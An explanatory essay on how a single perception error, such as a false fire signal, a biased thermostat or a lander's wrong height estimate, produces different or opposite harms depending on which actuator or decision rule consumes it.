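# How the same perception error causes opposite harms through different actuators and tools

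## From a sensor reading to a harmful act

In a machine that acts on the world, sensors take readings, software uses them to estimate the situation, and a rule turns the estimate into a command. If the estimate is wrong, the command may do harm, and the kind of harm depends on what the command operates. The same error can be a nuisance in one machine and fatal in another, and it can make two machines err in opposite directions. This pattern has no established name, but it occurs in planetary landers, aircraft, robot arms, driverless cars and AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks).

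A misperception is a reading, estimate or belief about the world that differs from the truth, whatever the cause. Steam in a smoke detector can cause one, and so can a broken wire or a wrong room number in a database. A machine's belief is a stored value that its later steps rely on, and the word does not imply that the machine has a mind.

### The links between world and harm

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the first half of this process for driverless cars. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data. Perception software combines the data from these sensors, a step called sensor fusion, into a "world model", typically a list of the road users around the car. It then passes the world model to the software that plans the car's movements. The world model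 is a state estimate, the machine's working picture of its situation. Any function that uses a state estimate to make a decision is a consumer of it, and one estimate may have many consumers.

A fire alarm has the same parts in a simpler form.

| Link | What it is | In a building with a fire alarm |
|---|---|---|
| World | The true situation | Steam from a shower, no fire |
| Sensor | A device that produces a reading | A smoke detector on the ceiling |
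| State estimate | The working picture | "Fire, second floor" on the alarm panel |
| Decision rule | What to do, given the picture | A schedule linking each detector to the equipment it operates |
| Action interface | The means of changing the world | Connections to door locks, gas cylinders and lift controls |
| Effect | The physical or digital change | A lock opens, gas flows, a lift stops |
| Harm | Injury, damage or other loss | Depends on who is where |

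A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable, and the harm is the resulting loss. For example, an unlocked exit in a dementia unit is a hazard, and if a resident wanders out and dies of cold, the death is the harm. Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before any accident, for the ways a system can get into hazardous conditions. Engineers use several methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

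The estimate can be wrong in several ways. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an object's state (the car underestimates another vehicle's speed), its existence (the car misses a road user) and its class (the car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist). Similarly, a fire panel can report a fire that does not exist, mistake steam for smoke, or put a real fire in the wrong room.

A system's mistakes in acting can be errors of commission, where it does something it should have left alone, or errors of omission, where it fails to do something it should have done. These do not correspond neatly to the false positives and false negatives of perception testing, where a false positive is a ghost object and a false negative is a real object the system misses. One false positive can cause both kinds of action error. If a system detects a fire that isn't there and unlocks a door, it commits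 an error of commission. If the same false detection takes a lift out of service, the error is one of omission for a wheelchair user on the sixth floor, because the lift fails to come.

### One false signal, three devices

False fire alarms are common. Fire crews in England attended 251,479 of them in the year to September 2025, 39% of all the incidents they attended, according to the UK housing ministry's (MHCLG) *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026). Of these, 169,717 were attributed to apparatus, a category that includes people setting off equipment by accident. Crews attended 40,351 building fires in the same year, about one for every four false alarms from apparatus.

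Many alarms operate other equipment as well as sounding a warning. According to BSI, the British standards body, the main British standard for fire alarms in non-domestic buildings also covers systems whose signals operate smoke control, door releases, fuel valves and lifts. Suppose steam sets off a detector in a building where the alarm controls a locked door, a gas extinguisher and a lift.

Part 4 of BSI's *Code of practice for the operation of fire protection measures* covers signals that unlock locked doors, open powered sliding doors, or release fire doors that normally stand open. A fire door shuts on release, so one signal opens some doors and closes others. An unlocked door is harmless to most people and may save them in a real fire, but it is dangerous where the lock was protecting somebody. In December 2015 an alarm unlocked the doors of a Liverpool care home, and cameras recorded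 a resident with vascular dementia leaving within 82 seconds. She was found dead on a nearby dock estate two weeks later, and a pathologist thought hypothermia had probably played a significant part. FIA's *Dementia patient found dead after fire alarm allowed her to walk out* (2016), a news item from the Fire Industry Association, a British trade body, does not make clear whether there was a fire, but the alarm would have unlocked the doors either way.

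A Yorkshire case has the opposite gap in its evidence. *Margaret Aitchison* (Mundy, 2024), a coroner's report, describes an alarm set off by a resident, which the fire service confirmed was false. The next morning, carers found another resident fatally injured at the foot of an unheated stairwell, beyond a fire door that should have been locked. The coroner criticised the checks made after the alarm but did not find that the alarm had released the door. Together, the two cases make it plausible that a false signal could open a door and lead to a death, but neither documents the whole sequence.

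Intruders can use the same connection on purpose. iDigHardware (2012), a trade blog on door hardware, warned that where building codes require magnetic locks to release on a fire alarm, anyone who pulls the alarm can get in.

Carbon dioxide systems put out fires by flooding a room with gas at a concentration that kills anyone inside. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* gives 34% as the minimum design concentration for flooding a room. Above 17%, a person loses consciousness and dies within about a minute of the first breath. The agency collected 51 incidents from 1975 to the late 1990s, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries. Most happened during maintenance or testing, and the report's table of causes attributes only three to false alarms. That count probably understates the part played by false signals, since the maintenance cases include one at a factory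 where workers installing equipment near a detector set off the system. A false signal in an empty switch room leads only to a refill and some lost time, but the agency left out discharges that hurt nobody, so the figures don't show how often false signals are harmless.

Ordinary lifts are stopped in a fire because they are unsafe, but stopping them can harm people who cannot take the stairs. For *Perspectives of Occupants with Mobility Impairments on Fire Evacuation and Elevators* (2016), Butler, Furman and colleagues interviewed 51 people with mobility impairments who worked in American office buildings, nearly all of whom depended on lifts to change floors. One described an emergency without fire in which all the lifts shut down. Co-workers helped this person, who was in considerable pain, down from the sixth floor one step at a time. The person then went down four more flights sitting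 to reach the car in the garage, and took over a week to recover. Others recalled waiting on upper floors for help that never came. These are volunteers' recollections and can't be used to estimate how often people are injured, but they show how a needless lift shutdown can harm people in no danger from fire.

The building's single error was to register a fire when there was none. The harm at the door depends on who is behind it or waiting outside. The harm from the gas depends on whether anyone is in the room, and the harm from the lift depends on whether anyone upstairs cannot walk down. In an empty office, all three are a nuisance.

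### What belongs to an action interface

An action interface is the set of actuators, tools and commands through which a system can act on a belief, together with their limits and default behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt often depends on parts other than the commands (unlock, discharge, stop), and these are easy to forget.

The rules for carbon dioxide systems mostly limit how the gas can be released. EPA describes alarms that sound before the gas flows, delays that give people time to leave, and lock-outs that physically block a discharge while people unfamiliar with the system are in the room. For systems with more than 300 pounds of gas on passenger vessels, the US Coast Guard requires at least 20 seconds between alarm and release. It also calls for a person to operate two separate controls, so that no single mistake releases the gas. A detector on such a ship may be just as wrong as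 one in a warehouse with automatic discharge, but on the ship a person must act before the gas is released.

Limits can also make things worse. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, investigated a death in a locked vault where a single device sounded the alarm and released carbon dioxide at the same time. The system could discharge only with the vault door shut. That limit makes sense for keeping the gas in, but it also meant that anyone inside during a discharge would be behind a closed door.

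A default is what equipment does when it receives no command. Some magnetic locks must open when the power fails, just as they do for a fire alarm. Engineers call this default "fail-safe", but the term is incomplete unless the danger is named, because a lock that fails open lets people escape a fire but also lets burglars in. FIA's *Guidance for BS 7273* (2020) therefore calls for a written clarification in the building's fire safety file if "fail-safe" refers to anything other than fire, such as security.

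A command's reversibility should be judged by whether someone can undo its effect before it causes harm, which depends on how soon anyone notices. Staff can reset a panel and relock a door in seconds, but the Liverpool resident was gone in 82 seconds, and relocking the door after that would only have kept her out. Releasing gas is even harder to reverse, because nobody can return the gas to the cylinder.

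### When the output is a screen

A state estimate sometimes goes to a person. A panel that displays "Fire, second floor" to a night carer is also an action interface, although it moves nothing, because the carer can evacuate the building, call the fire brigade, go and look, or press reset. If the alarm is wrong, the carer may notice before it has any effect.

Several institutions rely on this filter. NHS England's *Health Technical Memorandum 05-03*, the fire alarm guidance for English hospitals, permits a "seek and search" strategy in areas open to patients, so that staff look for a fire before the fire brigade is called. False alarms make patients miss appointments and disrupt their care, and the guidance recognises that some patients depend so heavily on treatment that evacuation could threaten their lives. The problem is worse in American schools, where someone may set off the alarm during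 a shooting and draw pupils into the corridors. iDigHardware (2023) reports official guidance under which some schools may stay in place for up to three minutes while a trained official investigates an unplanned alarm. After that they must evacuate, unless someone has verified that there is a shooter on the property.

People also filter out true signals. *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Irvine, 2022), a coroner's report, describes a 2018 fire in a London supported-living home. The detectors in a resident's flat worked, but the alarm panel directed staff to a room on the opposite side of the building, an error the wider organisation already knew about. Staff searched, found no smoke or flames, and reset the alarm. By the time they opened the right flat, the smoke was too thick for them to enter, and the resident died. The coroner put the delay in calling the emergency services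 at 28 to 43 minutes. Firefighters arrived within five minutes of the call.

The error there was a wrong location, and the harm it caused depended on who received it. The coroner criticised the alarm's lack of an automatic link to the fire service. With a link, the same wrong room number would still have sent staff to the wrong place, but fire engines would have been on their way while they searched. The jury counted the keypad lock on the resident's exit among the obstacles to her escape, whereas in Liverpool the danger came from a door that opened.

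*Paul Hutchinson* (Furniss, 2026) records a starker case, in which no wrong address misled anyone. In January 2025, a smoke detector in a sheltered flat sounded at 14:35 because the resident had set himself alight while smoking. A staff member silenced it and several other detectors, and the first call to the fire brigade came eight minutes later. The coroner gave no reason for the silencing. With four false alarms for every building fire, most people would be slow to believe the next alarm, though whether that happened here is a guess.

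### Who finds out what the signal will do

If the error is the same, what makes the harm differ, and who should be responsible for finding out?

British practice separates responsibility for a fire alarm from responsibility for the equipment it operates, such as lifts, gas valves and ventilation. According to the FIA guidance on these links, the alarm system ends at its output unit. Beyond that point another standard applies, and often another contractor takes over. The building's fire strategy or fire risk assessment, not the alarm designer, determines what each signal should operate. Engineers who commission the links check that the equipment responds as the schedule requires, but the guidance states explicitly that they do not check whether the schedule is appropriate. An owner also should not assume that a later service visit to the alarm has included a test of the lift.

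The same guidance calls for a record of the consequences if these arrangements fail to operate as designed. A door that unlocks on a false signal has operated as designed, so that requirement does not cover the consequences.

Some precautions against false signals already exist. Where a fire signal shuts down ventilation, the FIA wants extra protection against false alarms, such as coincidence detection, in which the system waits for more than one detector to agree. Gas valves usually respond to specific detectors and not to the general alarm. NHS England requires assurance on "cause-and-effect", the trade's term for the schedule, at every stage from design to maintenance. These precautions apply output by output, and they imply that the same signal can be reliable enough for one output but not for another. Whoever writes the fire strategy seems the natural person to consider all the outputs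 together, but that person's brief is fire, and the dangers from a false signal are cold, gas or stairs.

A better detector helps every system that uses its signal, but some errors will remain, and simply making a detector less sensitive means missing more fires. The detector's manufacturer cannot know which doors its product will open in a particular building, the lock company does not know how often the alarm misfires, and the care home knows its residents but may never have seen the schedule.

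Evidence from beyond buildings is even more scattered. Control engineers study how an estimate drives an actuator, accident investigators reconstruct single losses, and AI researchers test what software agents do with their tools. These fields rarely cite one another and use different words for the same links, so comparisons across them are usually inferences. The comparison between the door, the gas and the lift is also an inference, because the coroners, the EPA and the interviewers each studied their own part of the problem. Distinguishing opposite harms from merely different ones requires more exact conditions on how each consumer's command changes as the estimate moves away from the truth.

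## When one error produces opposite harms

In the building where steam set off the alarm, one false signal unlocked a door and stopped a lift. These caused opposite harms, because the door let out someone who should have stayed in, while the lift kept in someone who could safely have left. The same signal also released gas, which can kill by suffocation, but that harm is not the opposite of either. Predicting which pattern an error will follow requires knowing which way each consumer's command moves with the estimate and what that command does to the world. The prediction also depends on the sense in which two systems are making "the same" error.

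### What counts as the same error

Two systems may receive the same raw reading, as when one smoke detector feeds two control panels. They may share a state estimate, as the door, the gas and the lift did when one panel registered a fire. Or they may register the same false proposition, such as "there is a fire on the second floor", for unrelated reasons.

Two systems can receive the same reading and form different estimates. If one fire panel requires confirmation from a second detector and another does not, steam that triggers a single detector registers as a fire only on the second panel. The same estimate can also have different causes. A lander may register a touchdown because a jolt tripped a sensor in its leg, or because its software rejected a good altimeter reading.

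Research on driverless cars mostly defines errors by their content, regardless of cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a perception task has a correct output for every input and counts any other output as a misperception. One such task is finding the vehicles around the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) combines hardware and software causes into a single error rate, so a pedestrian missed because radiation flipped a bit counts the same as one missed because the model was badly trained.

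Calling two errors the same because they share a false proposition is convenient for counting errors but not for preventing them, since two buildings that share only that proposition need separate repairs. The definition of "same" also affects how much a comparison can prove. When one stored estimate drives two devices and the outcomes differ, the difference must arise after the estimate. Two machines with separate estimates that are wrong in the same way may also differ in how long the error lasted, what their other sensors showed and how their software was built.

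### Opposite actions and opposite harms

Two actions are opposite if one does too much of something and the other does too little. Two harms are opposite if one comes from too much of some quantity and the other from too little of it. High and low blood glucose cause opposite harms in this sense, and so, more loosely, do too much and too little freedom to leave a building. Suffocating in carbon dioxide and wandering out into the cold are different harms but not opposite ones, because they don't come from too much and too little of the same thing.

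The opposite harms an artificial pancreas can cause are not equally bad. The device measures a diabetic patient's glucose and pumps in insulin to lower it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (glucose too low), and too little causes hyperglycaemia (glucose too high). *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) gives a typical safe range of 4 to 11 mmol/L and treats hypoglycaemia as more severe, since patients can tolerate somewhat high glucose after a meal.

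Suppose the device also has a pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. If the sensor reads too high, the insulin pump gives too much and the glucagon pump gives too little. These opposite actions cause the same harm, because both leave the patient's glucose too low. Similarly, a lander that cuts its engines too early and one that runs them too long can both crash.

A single action can also cause two opposite harms. A water pump that runs too long empties the tank it draws from and floods the tank it fills.

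### Two consumers of one belief

Suppose consumer A should act exactly when a proposition S, such as "there is a fire", is true, and consumer B should act exactly when S is false. If both rely on a false belief that S is true, A acts when it should not, and B fails to act when it should. If both rely on a false belief that S is false, A fails to act when it should, and B acts when it should not.

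| Error | Door lock: should release only in a fire | Lift: should serve the upper floors only when there is no fire |
|---|---|---|
| System registers a fire, but there is none | Releases needlessly (commission) | Stops serving people who need it (omission) |
| System registers no fire, but there is one | Stays locked (omission) | Carries people towards danger (commission) |

The gas valve belongs in the same column as the lock because it, too, should act only in a fire. A false alarm therefore makes both act when they shouldn't, although the results may differ.

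Whether a perception error is too cautious or too bold therefore depends on which function uses the estimate. Oboril and colleagues can use fixed labels because they consider a single decision, whether to make an emergency manoeuvre such as hard braking. Their Type I errors overstate the risk and can cause needless braking, while their Type II errors understate it and can leave the car braking too little. Suppose the car overestimates the speed of the vehicle in front. For the braking function that is a Type II error, since the gap looks safer than it is. A function that plans overtaking would conclude from the same estimate that passing will take longer than it really would, which overstates the risk.

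To cause harm, a false belief also has to change what a consumer does. Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's safety decision. For a car following another, they count an error as dangerous when the real distance is less than the required safe distance but the perceived distance is greater. If the car needs 60 metres and has 40, perceiving 70 is dangerous. Perceiving 50 is also an error, but the software still detects that the car is too close. Even an error that changes the decision may be harmless, as when a car brakes on an empty road for an object that isn't there.

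Many consumers turn a command up or down rather than simply acting or refraining. Let g be the change in a consumer's command for each unit of change in the estimate, and let h be the change in the world for each unit of command. A small error b then changes the command by about g × b and the world by about h × g × b. Two consumers change their commands in opposite directions when their values of g have opposite signs, but they push the same quantity in opposite directions only when their products h × g have opposite signs.

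In the pancreas with two pumps, a higher reading means more insulin (g is positive) and less glucagon (g is negative). Insulin lowers glucose (h is negative) and glucagon raises it (h is positive). The product of g and h is negative for both pumps, so their opposite actions both lower the patient's glucose. Any controller that holds a quantity near a target has to push it down when the reading is high and up when the reading is low, so the product must be negative whatever the actuator. Two controllers that regulate the same quantity should therefore pass on a sensor's bias in the same direction.

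### A thermostat that reads 3 degrees high

A feedback controller repeatedly compares a measured value with a target and adjusts its command according to the difference, called the error. The simplest version makes the command proportional to the error, and it usually misses its target. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot driving up a slope. The robot needs a constant force to balance gravity, but a proportional controller produces force only while the robot is too slow, so the robot settles at a speed below its target. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), the shortfall is 50% of the requested change at the lowest controller setting and still 17% at five times that setting.

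Integral action removes the shortfall by adding up the error over time. With e for the error and two constants kp and ki, the command is

command = kp × e + ki × (accumulated e)

While any steady error remains, the accumulated term keeps growing and the command keeps changing. So if the system reaches a steady state, the error must be zero. Åström and Murray point out that this proof assumes only that a steady state exists, and the process need not be linear.

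Now add a faulty sensor. Let r be the target and y the true value, and let the sensor read y + b. The controller drives the measured error, r − (y + b), to zero. The true value therefore settles at

y = r − b

This result does not depend on the actuator. Boyd's lecture slides, *Integral action*, show that variations in the strength of the controlled equipment don't change where the output settles, provided that the system stays stable. The controller also cancels constant disturbances, such as a steady draught through a window, because the draught cools the room and the thermostat registers the change. Bias in the thermostat itself goes undetected, because the controller adjusts the room until the biased reading matches the target temperature.

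The more closely a controller follows its target, the more of the sensor's error it reproduces. Lecture notes from MIT (2012) describe good tracking and low sensitivity to sensor error as mutually exclusive, because the two relevant quantities always add up to one. A proportional controller that delivers only half of a requested change passes on only half of the bias, while a controller with integral action delivers the whole change and passes on the whole bias. More elaborate controllers do not necessarily avoid this problem. Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007), in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias*, found that for systems with one input and one output, a standard feedback arrangement cannot bring the output to its target if the sensor is biased and the actuator also has an offset.

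Suppose a thermostat with integral action has a target of 21°C and reads 3 degrees high. In winter the heater supplies heat until the display shows 21, when the room is at 18. In summer the cooler runs until the display shows 21, and again the room is at 18. *Introduction to HVAC Operational Faults Modeling*, part of the manual for the building energy simulation program EnergyPlus, models a thermostat's offset the same way, as an "equal and opposite" offset in the temperature setting.

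The heater does too little and the cooler does too much, but the occupants are 3 degrees too cold in both seasons. The fault lowers the winter bill by saving heating fuel and raises the summer bill by wasting electricity. The harm therefore reverses when it comes from the work done to reach the temperature (energy used, or wear on a compressor), but not when it comes from the temperature itself.

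### Limits, one-way actuators and latches

The result depends on whether the controller can keep adjusting. Real actuators have limits, and an actuator saturates when it reaches one. Åström and Murray write that at this point "the feedback loop is broken", because the actuator stays at its limit regardless of the sensor's reading.

Saturation can reduce the damage from a bad reading. On a hot day when the cooler can get the room no lower than 20°C, the faulty thermostat keeps it at full power, and the room ends up 1 degree too cold instead of 3. On a winter night when the heater can manage only 16°C, the faulty thermostat reads 19. That is still below the target, so the heater stays at full power, as it would with an accurate thermostat.

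Saturation can also cause harm later. While the actuator is stuck at its limit, the accumulated error keeps growing, and the controller must work off this surplus before it responds normally again. Engineers call this windup. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. The car starts climbing at 5 seconds and regains its target speed at 25, but the throttle stays fully open, so the car overshoots and doesn't settle until 40 seconds. A cooler that couldn't reach its false target of 18°C would build up the same kind of surplus, and could take the room below even that temperature when the evening turned cool. The standard remedy feeds the difference between the commanded and actual output back to the controller, which stops the surplus from building up. This removed the overshoot in the simulated car.

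A one-way actuator can push in only one direction, as a heater can warm a room but not cool it. On a mild day, when the room would stay at 21°C by itself, the faulty thermostat reads 24. If it controls only a heater, the heater stays off and nobody notices, but if it controls only a cooler, the cooler takes the room down to 18. The result that holds "whatever the actuator" therefore needs a qualification. The true temperature settles at r − b if the equipment can reach it, and otherwise at the nearest temperature it can reach. Compared with an accurate thermostat, these limits can shrink or cancel the bias's effect on the settled temperature, but they cannot reverse it.

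With an insulin pump, the one-way limit is more serious. The control law in *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026), a paper on the artificial pancreas, keeps the infusion rate between zero and a maximum, since a pump cannot take insulin back out. *Design of a synthetic integral feedback circuit* (2021) describes the restriction to non-negative inputs as a general problem for integral control. Under the simple formula with a target of 6 mmol/L, a sensor that reads 3 too high steers the patient's true glucose towards 3, below the safe minimum of 4. A sensor that reads 3 too low steers it towards 9, which is still within the usual range. These figures only illustrate the asymmetry, because they leave out meals, the complexity of real controllers, and timing. Timing matters because a heater can rewarm a room that got too cold during a brief sensor fault, but after an insulin overdose the pump can only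 stop and wait.

The result fails more completely when a system has a latched mode, which it stays in until someone resets it. For example, a boiler may lock itself out after a single reading above its limit. A false reading that lasts one second can then leave a house without heat all night. Once the boiler has locked out, the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature regardless of the size of the sensor's error.

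Latches can also produce opposite harms, which continuous control rules out. Suppose two pump rooms have identical temperature sensors, and both sensors briefly give an absurdly high reading. Both controllers reject the reading as a fault and switch to a fallback action until a technician arrives. One fallback is full heat, to protect the pipes from frost, and the other is no heat, to prevent a fire. One room overheats and the other freezes, because the controllers have stopped correcting the temperature and their fallbacks are based on different assumptions about which danger is worse.

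### How sure a system should be before it acts

Unlocking a door or releasing gas is a decision made once, often on uncertain evidence. Suppose the state estimate gives a probability p that there is a fire. Acting is a mistake if there is no fire, which has probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_FA (FA for "false act"). Refraining is a mistake if there is a fire, and that mistake costs C_M (M for "miss"). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FA and the expected cost of refraining is p × C_M. Acting is at least as good when (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_M, which rearranges to

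p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the example of a false positive that is four times as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Low thresholds can look strange because they require acting on something that is probably false. Elkan (2001) observed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

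If correct decisions also have costs, C_FA and C_M should each be the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. This is easy to get wrong. Elkan criticised the cost table of a well-known German loan dataset, which assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

The table below uses invented costs for alerting a security guard and for releasing carbon dioxide, both at a 20% chance of fire.

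| | Alert to a guard | Gas release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting when there is no fire | 1 | 90 |
| Cost of refraining when there is a fire | 99 | 10 |
| Threshold | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost of acting at p = 0.2 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Expected cost of refraining at p = 0.2 | 19.8 | 2 |
| Better decision | Send the alert | Hold the gas |

If 0.2 is the right probability, both decisions are right, even though one device acts and the other doesn't. Different actions based on the same probability are therefore not in themselves a sign of error.

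Silva Filho and colleagues stress that one outcome cannot show whether a probability is wrong, because a forecast of an 80% chance of rain allows for some dry days. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run, it rains on about 80% of the days with that forecast. Their paper reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920, in which 15 forecasts fell between 40% and 49% and it rained on 8 of those occasions, or 53%. With so few cases, the gap may be due to chance. If the gap was real, it would have misled someone who acted once the forecast chance of rain reached 50%, but not someone who acted at 10%.

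Suppose the fire system reports 0.2, but there is a fire on 95% of the occasions when it does. Sending the alert is still the right decision, but the gas should be released, because holding it has an expected loss of 9.5 and releasing it only 4.5. If instead there is a fire on only one such occasion in a thousand, holding the gas is right and sending the alert is wrong, because the alert has an expected loss of about 1.0 and staying silent only 0.1.

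Each of these errors affects only one device because only one threshold lies between the reported probability and the true one. Hu and Wu (2024) make the same point with umbrellas in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. If the forecast probability of rain is 40% but the real frequency is 20%, someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more loses nothing, because both figures lead to the same decision. Someone who takes one at 30% or more carries an umbrella they would have left at home had the forecast been accurate.

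Different thresholds alone cannot turn one error into opposite mistakes. If both consumers act when the probability is high, an overestimate can only make them act when they shouldn't, and an underestimate can only make them refrain when they shouldn't. For opposite mistakes, one consumer must act when the probability is low. Suppose the lift keeps running only while the chance of fire is 0.05 or less. If the system reports 0.2 when the true chance is 0.001, the guard gets a needless alert and the lift stops when it should keep running. The two-consumer condition applies to probabilities as it does to true-or-false beliefs.

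Calibration protects all consumers together, at least on average. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older result that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision makers who trust them could do better by swapping some actions for others, however they weigh the possible errors. A designer with only one consumer in mind can use a weaker standard. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on judging medical classifiers, notes that an estimator can be calibrated at a single threshold and elsewhere only has to put cases on the correct side of it. A fire detector tuned for the alert never needs to tell 0.2 from 0.95, since both are far above the alert's threshold of 0.01. If someone later connects the gas valve to the detector, the difference between 0.2 and 0.95 determines whether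 the gas flows, and all the earlier tests of the alert may have missed the problem.

### Whether perception is really to blame

The consequences depend heavily on the decision rule, and sometimes the rule is at fault rather than the perception. Given the values in the table, a gas valve set to release at a probability of 0.2 would be wrong even if an estimate of 0.2 were exactly right, so a better detector would not fix the problem. One way to locate the fault is to imagine correcting the estimate while keeping the rule, and then the reverse. With the badly set valve, only changing the rule helps. If the valve is correctly set at 0.9 but the system reports 0.2 when it should report 0.95, correcting the estimate is enough, and the rule was the best available to anyone who trusted the number.

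The weak point in that answer is its assumption that the decision maker trusts the forecast. Hu and Wu note that a decision maker who sees enough outcomes will learn how to interpret a biased forecast instead of taking it at face value. A tenant who knows that the thermostat reads 3 degrees high can set it to 24 to get a room at 21. If the bias is steady and known, failing to allow for it does look like a fault in the rule.

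Still, fixing the problem there is awkward because each consumer needs its own correction, and one that acts rarely, like a gas valve, may never produce enough outcomes to learn from. Silva Filho and colleagues make a similar argument about classifiers. Users can find a good threshold for a badly calibrated classifier by trial, but they have to find a new one whenever the relative severity of different errors changes, whereas recalibrating the classifier once works for every decision rule. Corrections also remain after the fault is fixed. When a technician replaces the thermostat, a setting of 24 starts to mean 24, and the old correction introduces an error.

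How people assign blame for a crash depends partly on what they assume. Salay and colleagues treat a crash as caused by misperception on the assumption that every other component works as designed. That is a sensible way to divide up a safety argument, but it rules out a faulty decision rule as a cause. They define a hazard as a driving scenario together with a pattern of misperceptions that leads to a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle over several camera frames, a lapse that would hurt nobody if the car were parked.

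So the objection refutes the claim that perception alone is to blame, but not the narrower claim that one false estimate can make two consumers err in opposite directions. This can happen even when both consumers have sensible rules, as the lock and the lift do.

### Whether the error is ever quite the same

Another objection is that the action interface affects what a machine perceives, so two machines with different interfaces never really make the same error. A robot's hand can block its own camera, and an AI agent's tools return text that changes what the agent believes next. A car that brakes for an object that isn't there takes longer to reach the spot, so its software has more chances to drop or confirm the detection. In Salay and colleagues' notation, the probability of a given camera image and output depends on which perception component the car uses. This makes sense because the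 component's mistakes affect where the car goes and therefore what it sees.

This is partly true of the thermostat. In both seasons it ends up showing 21 in a room at 18, but the readings along the way differ because a heater and a cooler change the room differently. Only the 3-degree bias stays the same, and even that may change if the thermostat hangs in the path of cold air from the cooler, where it could read high in winter and low in summer. For a machine that runs continuously, "the same misperception" should therefore mean the same sensor fault, not the same history of readings.

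The difficulty is smaller for a single decision. An experimenter can insert the same false value into two simulated systems at the same moment and compare what they do. The interface cannot alter that error until the systems respond, and whatever they perceive afterwards counts as part of the effect. Real accidents seldom allow such a clean comparison. The fire panel comes close, because one stored signal reaches both the lock and the lift. Two landers that wrongly register a touchdown have only the content of the error in common, and their sensors, software and surroundings may differ as much as their engine controls do.

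## One wrong height, several controls: landers and aircraft

The navigation software in two landers computed that they had reached the surface when they were still high above it, although both altimeters were working. In October 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli switched off its engines 3.7 kilometres above Mars and fell. In April 2023, the Japanese lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 kept its engines running high above the Moon until it ran out of fuel and fell.

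### A height below the ground

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) craft that rehearsed the landing of a later Mars mission. Its software tracked the lander's attitude (which way it was pointing) by adding up readings from gyroscopes, which measure how fast a craft is turning. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of ESA's inquiry report, traces the crash to the second or so after the parachute opened.

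The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure, which saturated them. The gyroscope unit raised a flag, and while the flag stayed up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, though it was swinging back and forth. When the flag cleared, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down when it was hanging upright. The engineers believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, too short to cause more than a few degrees of error, but nobody had measured its duration when they accepted the unit. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had been that short.

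For about 55 seconds the error did no harm. The lander hung from its parachute, swinging by less than 3 degrees, and a timer released the front heat shield. The attitude began to matter when the radar altimeter came on, because the radar measured distance along the lander's own axis and the software needed the attitude to convert that distance into a height:

height = range × cos(angle from the vertical)

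Suppose the radar measures a range of 4 km. For a lander hanging straight down, the cosine is 1 and the height is 4 km. With an estimated angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.966 and the computed height is −3.9 km. The measured range is correct, but the computed height is almost 8 km too low. A negative cosine makes the height negative at any range, so the estimate would have stayed below the ground all the way down.

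A check comparing the radar's data with data from the motion sensors failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The designers had planned for a faulty radar but assumed the attitude estimate was correct. The software also did not test whether a height was plausible. A rule that height cannot be negative would have caught the error. The radar echoes were also evidence against the attitude estimate, since a lander pointing its radar at the sky would receive none from the ground.

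Two consumers then acted on the false height. One released the parachute and rear shell when the height fell below a computed limit, and a height below the ground met that condition at once. The other shut down the thrusters when the lander's energy, a combination of height and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 m/s², the usual sum for each kilogram is

energy = 3.7 × height + ½ × speed²

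At a true height of 3.7 km, the false height was about −3,600 metres, which makes the first term about −13,000 joules. The lander would have had to be falling at more than 160 metres per second to cancel that, faster than the 150 at which it hit the ground. The condition for shutdown was therefore true from the start, and the thrusters ran for 3 seconds only because their control logic did not allow an earlier stop. They should have run for 30, according to ESA's public summary, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The computer also switched on the equipment meant for use after landing. The shutdown came eight seconds after the software accepted the radar, and the lander hit the ground 34 seconds after that.

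### A correct height rejected

The software on Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander from the Tokyo company ispace, combined a height predicted from motion sensors with readings from a laser rangefinder. The two agreed for most of the descent. When the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured height rose by the same amount. According to ispace (2023), the gap between the two heights exceeded the software's limit, so the software treated the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

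The designers had added this filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor. It would have suited the original landing site, which SpaceNews describes as a plain with few craters. The company chose a new site inside the crater after the critical design review in 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the ground along the new route.

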